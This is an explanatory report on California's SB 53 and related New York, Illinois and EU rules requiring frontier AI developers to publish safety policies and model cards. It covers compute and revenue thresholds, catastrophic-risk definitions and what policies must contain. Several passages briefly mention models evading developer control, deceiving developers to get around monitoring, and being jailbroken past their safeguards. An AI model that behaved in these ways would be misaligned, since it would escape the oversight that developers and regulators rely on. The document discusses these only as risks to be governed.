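# Mandatory safety policies and model cards for frontier AI developers: what the law requires and how far leading labs already comply

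## What safety policies and model cards are, and how they became law

Safety policies and model cards are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models describe the models' dangers and the precautions they take. A safety policy sets a company's standing rules on which severe risks it will test for and how it will respond to bad results. A model card reports on a single model and is usually published the day that model is released. Developers first published both voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish them. New York, Illinois and the European Union have related rules.

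California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that develop such models and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Several of these companies had published safety policies and model cards on their websites well before the law took effect, so it is not obvious how much the law changed. That depends on what it requires, how much of this the companies' documents already satisfy, and what further disclosure would add.

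### The two documents

A safety policy consists mostly of conditional promises. For example, a company's policy might say: "Before each release, we will test whether the model can guide someone with a bachelor's degree in biology through making a dangerous virus. If it can, we will hold the model back until it reliably refuses such requests and our security can keep thieves from copying it." The level of ability that triggers the extra precautions is called a capability threshold. California law calls the whole document a "frontier AI framework". Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

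Fernhill's promise simplifies an example from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that set out the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its example, a developer whose model could help with bioweapons must ensure that nobody, including employees, can get that help from the model, and that nobody can steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot rule out such misuse must not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot rule out theft, it must protect the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. METR said a good policy should cover the test results that would mean it was unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the testing procedure, a readiness to pause, and a way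 for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word.

The card for Fernhill's third model might be a page long and contain the following facts. Fernhill released the model on 4 March, and it reads and writes text in twenty languages. It is meant for office work, and customers may not use it for medical diagnosis. In the virus test, biology graduates got no further with the model than with a search engine, so it stays below the threshold in the safety policy. Labs often call a longer model card a system card. SB 53 requires developers to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, but a model card that contains the required information is enough.

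A reader needs the safety policy to know what test result would have stopped the release, and the model card to know the actual result.

### From voluntary practice to law

Model cards came before safety policies and addressed a different concern. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about systems such as face recognition, whose errors had been discovered only after the products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues later showed that such systems made more errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The proposal therefore called for separate test results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, as well as a statement of what the model should and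 should not be used for, an idea drawn from warning labels on food and toys. The two sample cards described a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Frontier labs, and later California, adopted the basic format of a public record, published at release, of a model's uses, limits and test results.

Safety policies focused on catastrophic risks from the start. Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023, and Anthropic soon afterwards described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. In its announcement, Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time in level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic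 misuse. Anthropic promised unusually strong security for these models and said it would not deploy them if expert testers, acting as attackers, still found any meaningful risk of such misuse. It had not yet written the safeguards for level 4 and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

The 2023 policy focused on very large disasters, such as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A policy written in the voluntary period therefore may not cover every risk the law covers.

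METR (2024) counted three detailed policies as of May 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR expected voluntary promises to fall short. In October 2023 it reworded its essay after readers worried that it was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, shows that each policy had to set thresholds beyond which a risk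 would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below them, it was not to develop or deploy the model. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

The text provides no penalty for a company that does nothing, and compliance was uneven. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with published policies, all of them signatories. Eight other signatories, including Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung, were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

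California had meanwhile tried to legislate with State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required far more than publication. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, developers would have needed safety protocols and a means of complete shutdown before they began training a frontier model. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have overseen the whole system. Penalties for harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

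Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In a message quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that it singled out large and expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. The same day, he named the people who would help develop an alternative in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024): the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

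Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June 2025. The group argued for openness about a model's risks and the developer's precautions, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill. Among other comparisons, the report cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group reasoned that AI labs know the most about what their own models can do, and that policymakers need access to that knowledge.

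Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he added the group's ideas on transparency to it. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his announcement, presented the new duties as a way to turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law and give every large developer the same obligations. Legislators then narrowed the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies' risk assessments of models in internal use would no longer be public. The committee's analyst called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no specific standards for the disclosures.

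Anthropic supported the bill even though, as it told the committee, the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. Its argument was about competition. Without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might have more and more reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure in order to keep up. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted changes. They thought $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they objected that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with risky models, for which they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the example. (Newsom had said something close to this about SB 1047. The law he eventually signed still selects models by the scale of their training.)

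He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and the announcement from the Governor of California (2025) credited the expert report as a foundation of the law. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made published safety policies an industry best practice, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" for transparency and public protection. METR's tally supports the point about consistency but is weaker evidence on sufficiency, because METR recorded which elements a policy contained and not how good they were.

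Other governments acted at about the same time. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before Newsom signed California's law. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to meet those duties. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois also has related rules.

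### Publication, adherence and adequacy

Saying that a lab "complies" can mean at least three things: that it has published the required document with the required contents (publication), that it does what the document says (adherence), or that following the document would keep the risk acceptably low (adequacy). The Seoul commitments already distinguished adherence from adequacy. Under their last clause, signatories should explain what role outsiders have in assessing each.

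Fernhill can pass the test of publication and still fail on adherence and adequacy. Suppose its policy is on its website and covers every topic on California's list, which is enough for publication. In June the company is running late with its fourth model, so it skips the virus test and relies on the results for the third. It fails on adherence because it had promised a test before each release, though no one could tell this from the website. Suppose also that the policy's small print counts the threshold as crossed only if the model leads a biology graduate through every step without a mistake. Fernhill could then sell, without extra safeguards, a model that gets nine steps out of ten right, and a buyer could get the tenth from a knowledgeable friend. The policy fails on adequacy because it would allow this even if Fernhill had run every test on time.

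SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, so a company that breaks its own policy also breaks the law. The law sets no comparable standard for whether the policy is adequate. The developer must describe how it sets its thresholds and reviews its safeguards, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The legislators acknowledged this limit in their last finding, where they wrote that they intended to create transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

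Anyone can check online whether a developer has published its safety policy and model cards. It is harder to check whether the developer follows its policy, because the evidence is in test records, dates and internal decisions that outsiders seldom see unless an employee, a regulator or an auditor reveals them. Even someone with all the records could be unsure whether the policy is adequate, since people who agree on what a model can do may disagree about how much risk is tolerable or how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. For example, in 2023 Anthropic wrote of thousands of deaths, while in 2025 California set its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

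## Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

SB 53 applies to a company only once it starts to train a large enough model. The company's revenue then determines whether it must publish a safety policy, and the law's definition of a catastrophe determines which dangers the policy must address. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's definitions. The European Union uses a lower threshold and gives officials more discretion.

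### Models and developers in California

The California Legislature defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

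A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use the amount of computing power that defines one. Because intended computing power counts, a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are those that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety policy, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report for each new model. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large one in January 2027.

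To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. On a plain reading, this includes a release to a few chosen customers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models, which were unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations that could use them to speed up security fixes. Those models were apparently already deployed, because the organizations had them for use.

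### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The factor of six in the formula is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only the parameters used.

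Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This total is 4 percent short of California's threshold, so a developer that stops there has not trained a frontier model. But each further token takes about 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would bring the model to the threshold. Reinforcement learning can get there sooner, because the model must also generate the attempts it learns from. The law counts computing "for" reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating those attempts. A developer that planned the extra training from the start has been a frontier developer since the first run began.

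### Catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

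- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

There are three exclusions. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. Under a separate clause, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a billion-dollar fall in a company's market value does not count.

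Some summaries make the definition look broader than it is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists large-scale harm and help with weapons as if either were enough, but the statute requires both. Even expert advice on a poison that could kill ten people is therefore outside the definition.

The condition about human oversight leaves a larger gap. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, approves each step of the attack and does $2 billion of damage. The attack does not fit the second item on the list, because a human supervised it, or the third, because the model followed its user's instructions. Labs may well test for this kind of misuse, but the definition does not clearly require them to. The definition also does not cover thousands of separate frauds that add up to a billion dollars, unless they can be treated as one incident.

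### New York, Illinois and the European Union

A 2026 amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. The original act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also drops the provision on smaller models and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research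 at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but the duty to publish a safety policy starts only in 2028. The wording differs slightly, as Illinois leaves out the phrase about computing power a developer "intends to use" and does not treat sharing a model mainly for research as deployment.

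The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The 400-billion-parameter model above, just short of the American threshold, is at almost ten times the European one. Sexton notes that officials can also designate a model trained with less compute, case by case, because of what it can do. The American state laws have no equivalent provision.

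| | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the strictest duties | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Model must have a link to the state; academic exemption |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Safety policies required from 2028 |
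| European Union | More than 10^25 operations (presumed systemic risk) | None | Officials can designate models below the threshold |

The tenfold difference affects how many models are covered. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, had identified 33 models that it believed were over 10^25 operations. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labelled speculative. It had no estimate for several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

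### Which companies are covered

The laws clearly cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The law firm McDonald Hopkins names the first three as likely to be affected by the Illinois law, which has the same thresholds as California's. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models over the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably cross it soon. Whether xAI's own revenue meets the revenue threshold hardly matters, because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue counts under the affiliate rule.

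Meta and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test and are probably covered, but there is less public evidence that they pass the computing-power test. Epoch AI's preliminary figure for Meta's largest model in mid-2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, was 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The estimate for Mistral Large 2, from France's Mistral AI, was further below the threshold, at 2.1 × 10^25. Meta and Mistral have both released newer models since.

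A lab can also raise billions of dollars from investors and train an enormous model before it has much revenue. Investment does not count as revenue, so under SB 53 the lab would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and it would not need a safety policy or be subject to the law's civil penalties. The law firm Steptoe suggests that a lab's affiliates might include its major investors, whose revenue could bring it over the $500 million threshold. But the statute defines affiliates by control, a term it leaves undefined, and a minority shareholder would not ordinarily have control. New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have covered such a lab. California legislators narrowed their bill in response to opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly, 2025).

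It is less clear whether the laws cover companies that adapt someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that firms which only use others' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, but this does not settle the status of a firm that trains a downloaded model further. *California Enacted AI Bills* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, and the original training counted towards the total computing power, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer. It could not calculate that total, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used. If the original training did not count, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools,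 could deploy highly capable models with little oversight.

To Curl, the statute seems to count the compute used in the original training, and JD Supra's *California SB 53* likewise advises companies to add up the compute for every model they have fine-tuned or modified. But Airbnb could fairly respond that the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and that it would have used only a small fraction of the total. The text supports both readings. Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

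Alibaba and other Chinese developers of downloadable models get no exemption for being foreign or for giving their models away. Publishing a model for download counts as deployment because it lets anyone copy and modify the model. But the compute threshold may exclude these developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that it would not cover DeepSeek's models of the time. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that models from ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei used 1.1 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold but well below the American one. Whether Alibaba is covered therefore depends on how much compute it used for training, which it has not published. Even if the law covered a Chinese company, California might struggle to collect a penalty if the company had no business in the United States.

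Last, a developer can build a capable model with less compute through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may come close to the teacher's performance with far less compute. California's definition counts compute used to modify an earlier model but does not mention compute used to train a teacher, so a student trained from scratch with 10^25 operations would seem to fall outside it. If OpenAI trained both models, it would still need a safety policy because of the teacher, but it could release the student without a transparency report. If another company trained the student on answers collected from OpenAI's model, that company might have no duties at all.

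### Compute and revenue as tests of danger

Critics object that neither number measures danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point to tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack, or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that better training methods could produce riskier models below 10^26 operations. Over time, a fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 by 2030, many of which will presumably be unremarkable by then. He would rather define the frontier by what models can do.

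Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agrees in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that a threshold based on a model's characteristics alone may become obsolete. It suggests covering developers that have spent at least $100 million in total on computing power. This would include a rich lab with no revenue, but not a developer that has only made a cheap copy of an expensive model.

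The main reply is that a developer can work out the size of a training run before it starts and can read last year's revenue from its accounts. A test based on dangerous abilities would require a trained model and reliable experiments, so the developer might not learn that the law covered it until training was over. Thresholds also spare small companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's draft expert report, defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportional, but accepts that numerical thresholds are especially likely to go out of date. Compute is also a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, according to Epoch AI.

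This is a good argument for using compute to decide which developers must look for danger, since their safety policies then have to address what the models can do. It is less persuasive for models that fall below the threshold, because nobody has to assess those. Compute is also easy to check mostly for the developer. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose true figures it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. Official lists will help somewhat, though they will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt. Illinois must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with the state, and New York has the same requirement from 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business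 Law Section 1428*.

California's legislators expected the definitions to need updating. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. They also ordered a yearly review of the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology, which is responsible for the review, took public comments until 1 June 2026. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faced in carrying out the law.

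The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, so the legislature must vote on any new threshold. The mandatory review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, including its condition about human oversight.

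## What the laws require in a safety policy

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in its safety policy, but lets the developer decide what to say about each. New York and Illinois use the same ten. In the European Union, most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which goes into far more detail about what a policy must contain. Under the Code, developers give the full policy to officials, but the public may see only a summary.

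### Four strict verbs and a loose one

The developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its policy. Suppose Fernhill, the invented lab in the earlier examples, wants a safety board to review every release. It must write this requirement into the policy, because an unwritten practice doesn't count. Implementing the policy means appointing the board, and complying with it means having the board review every release, including any that are running late. Fernhill must also post the policy "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, so a link buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

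SB 53 is much looser about the policy's contents, which need only describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. If Fernhill wrote that it would release any model with less than a one-in-five chance of contributing to a catastrophe, it would have described its approach to releases, and SB 53 sets no risk limit that would rule this out. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set such a limit.

California's law sets a minimum standard for safety policies, but a low one. The Legislature defines the policy as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of good intentions would probably not qualify. The provision on thresholds is written as if the developer uses some. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to further its purposes, which would help the Attorney General argue that an empty answer does not comply. But these arguments would have to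 be made in court. No California agency can settle them in advance, because the only regulations the act authorizes concern federal rules on incident reporting. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed the level of detail in safety policies among the choices California had to make.

The laws also give companies a reason to be vague, because they strictly require companies to follow their policies but only loosely define what the policies must describe. Fernhill could hardly break a promise to "take biological risk into account", but if it promises to run its virus test before every release, the state can sue when it releases a model without running the test.

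Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime "foundational but limited" and questioned whether rules centered on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. The score depends on the choice of principles, but the question is fair. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the design by arguing that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that rules written too early could entrench bad practice. The state therefore lets companies choose their own methods, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks what they report. That defense needs policies specific enough to check, and an official cannot verify a statement that Fernhill "applies appropriate safeguards."

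### Thresholds, safeguards and releases

Three of the ten subjects concern how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and what it does next.

Fernhill could meet the requirement on capability thresholds with one sentence: "We treat a model as dangerous if our experts conclude that it could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction." But two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The sentence also omits the other dangers in the legal definition of catastrophic risk, such as unsupervised cyberattacks. In a full answer, Fernhill would set a threshold for each danger and explain how it measures it. For viruses, it might say that a model crosses the threshold if biology graduates using it complete 15 of 20 laboratory steps. It would add that it tests a version trained not to refuse, since a criminal may find a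 way around the refusals, and that it treats an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

The policy must then explain how the developer applies safeguards in response to those assessments. A developer could write only that it applies "protections appropriate to the results". A fuller explanation ties each threshold to particular protections and specifies how well they must work. For instance, Fernhill might keep the model from customers until ten professional testers have spent two weeks trying, and failing, to get virus instructions out of it. Without such a standard, a weak filter would satisfy the policy as well as a strong one.

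The policy must also cover how the developer reviews the assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The statute does not specify how much use is extensive. A sentence such as "Senior leaders consider all safety results before release" would probably meet the requirement, though it would leave those leaders free to release a model after a terrible result. SB 53 does not require that any result block a release. A fuller policy from Fernhill would name the people who decide, list the evidence they must see, state which results would block a release, and disclose whether the chief executive can overrule the decision-makers.

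### Outside assessors, security and incidents

The law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and whether its safeguards work. A statement such as "We may invite outside experts to test our models where appropriate" barely covers the first purpose and doesn't address the second. A developer that used no third parties could perhaps meet this requirement by saying so. To judge the quality of outside testing, a reader would also need to know who the testers are, whether they start before release, how long they get, whether they can try the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

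The policy must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It therefore has to cover dishonest employees as well as hackers, and tampering as well as theft. For example, an engineer who secretly trained a model to favor his own interests would have modified the weights without stealing them. A minimal answer would be "We use industry-standard cybersecurity". A full answer would specify which attackers the company expects to stop, since defenses that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. It would also describe the main controls, such as how many people can access the weights and whether copying them requires two people's approval. The law reasonably allows a company to keep some of this secret.

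The policy must also explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Fernhill could write that staff report problems to the safety team, which investigates. But staff will notice only some incidents, and the legal definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A fuller policy would therefore specify which activity the company records, who reads the records, who can shut a model down at any hour, and who informs the state. A separate part of the law sets the reporting deadlines, which apply regardless of the policy.

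### Governance, internal use and standards

A policy with good tests and thresholds still needs someone to make sure that people use them. SB 53 requires "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", and a single sentence making the chief executive responsible for the policy would arguably meet this requirement. That arrangement is weak if the chief executive is also the person who most wants to release the model. A better one would give the job to someone who does not run research or sales, has a budget and can report directly to the board. It would also require a written record of each departure from the policy.

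The list covers internal use separately because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model will get around the systems meant to oversee it. If Fernhill said only that it runs the same tests on internal models as on public ones, it could still be testing just before public release, after the model had spent months writing the company's code. In a full answer, Fernhill would state when testing starts, which systems the model can reach (its own training code, for example), and how the company monitors what the model does there.

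The last subject, which the statute lists first, is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-agreed best practices. A useful answer would name each standard, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, show which part of the policy follows it, and explain any departure. A sentence like "We monitor relevant standards and take them into account" would commit Fernhill to nothing. The statute does not make any particular standard compulsory, but if the industry came to agree on a specific test for virus-making ability, a company that left it out would have to explain why its approach to best practice omitted the best-known example.

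### Changing the policy

The last subject the policy must cover is how the developer revisits and updates it. Fernhill could write that it does so every year and whenever necessary, but a full answer would list the events that trigger an early review, such as a serious incident or a sudden jump in test scores, and include who approves changes.

A developer must also describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This matters because developers now update their models frequently. If Fernhill counted only models with a new name as substantially modified, it could improve a model for a year without publishing a new report. The Attorney General could object that the statute requires a report for any "substantially modified version", whatever Fernhill's policy says, but the developer proposes the first definition.

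The developer must review its policy at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this as a duty to update every year. That is slightly too strong, because the developer can leave the policy unchanged if it finds nothing to change. When the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

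The 30 days appear to run from the change, so the public may learn of it after the fact. Suppose Fernhill drops its virus test on 1 May, releases a model on 10 May and publishes the new policy on 31 May. For three weeks, customers use a model that skipped a test still promised on the company's website. Fernhill could breach a different clause, which bans materially misleading statements about compliance with the policy but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The statute does not define "material", and it does not require anyone to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The rule does bar companies from quietly removing a promise.

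Companies may also redact parts of the published policy to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, but California's act does not require them to send it to the state.

### New York and Illinois

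The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's ten subjects, the yearly review and the 30-day rule. The New York State Senate changed one phrase, so that the policy must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A company that does no outside testing can still have an approach to it, but would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles such testing. Fernhill's line about inviting experts "where appropriate" would seem too vague under this wording.

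New York also has a regulator that can decide what counts as detail. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules. The act lets that office consider further reporting and publication requirements, and specifically mentions having developers submit their policies. New York, unlike California, can therefore tighten its requirements without another vote in the legislature.

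Illinois kept California's looser word, "approaches". Its safety policy requirement takes effect in 2028, along with a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance. Illinois also lets developers follow an approved federal standard in place of the whole act, including the safety policy, if the standard covers catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires outside audits. In California and New York, an approved federal standard can replace only the state's incident reporting rules.

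Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". The first view is more accurate about the contents of a safety policy. A single policy detailed enough for New York should meet the other two states' requirements, though the company will still have to prepare for the Illinois auditor.

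### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. One way to show compliance is to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which explains how to meet these duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

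A signatory's policy must describe the risk process set out in the Code. Before it puts a model on the market, the company identifies the risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

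The Code covers risks that California's definition leaves out, including manipulation. It also does not exclude cyberattacks that a human supervises or set a minimum number of deaths.

For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then compares the result with "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities, so that the company decides on its response before it needs one. Unlike California's law, the Code also requires the company to estimate in its policy when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

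The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. If Fernhill's tier were 15 of 20 laboratory steps, and its past tests had tended to understate ability by two steps, it might act when a test showed 13.

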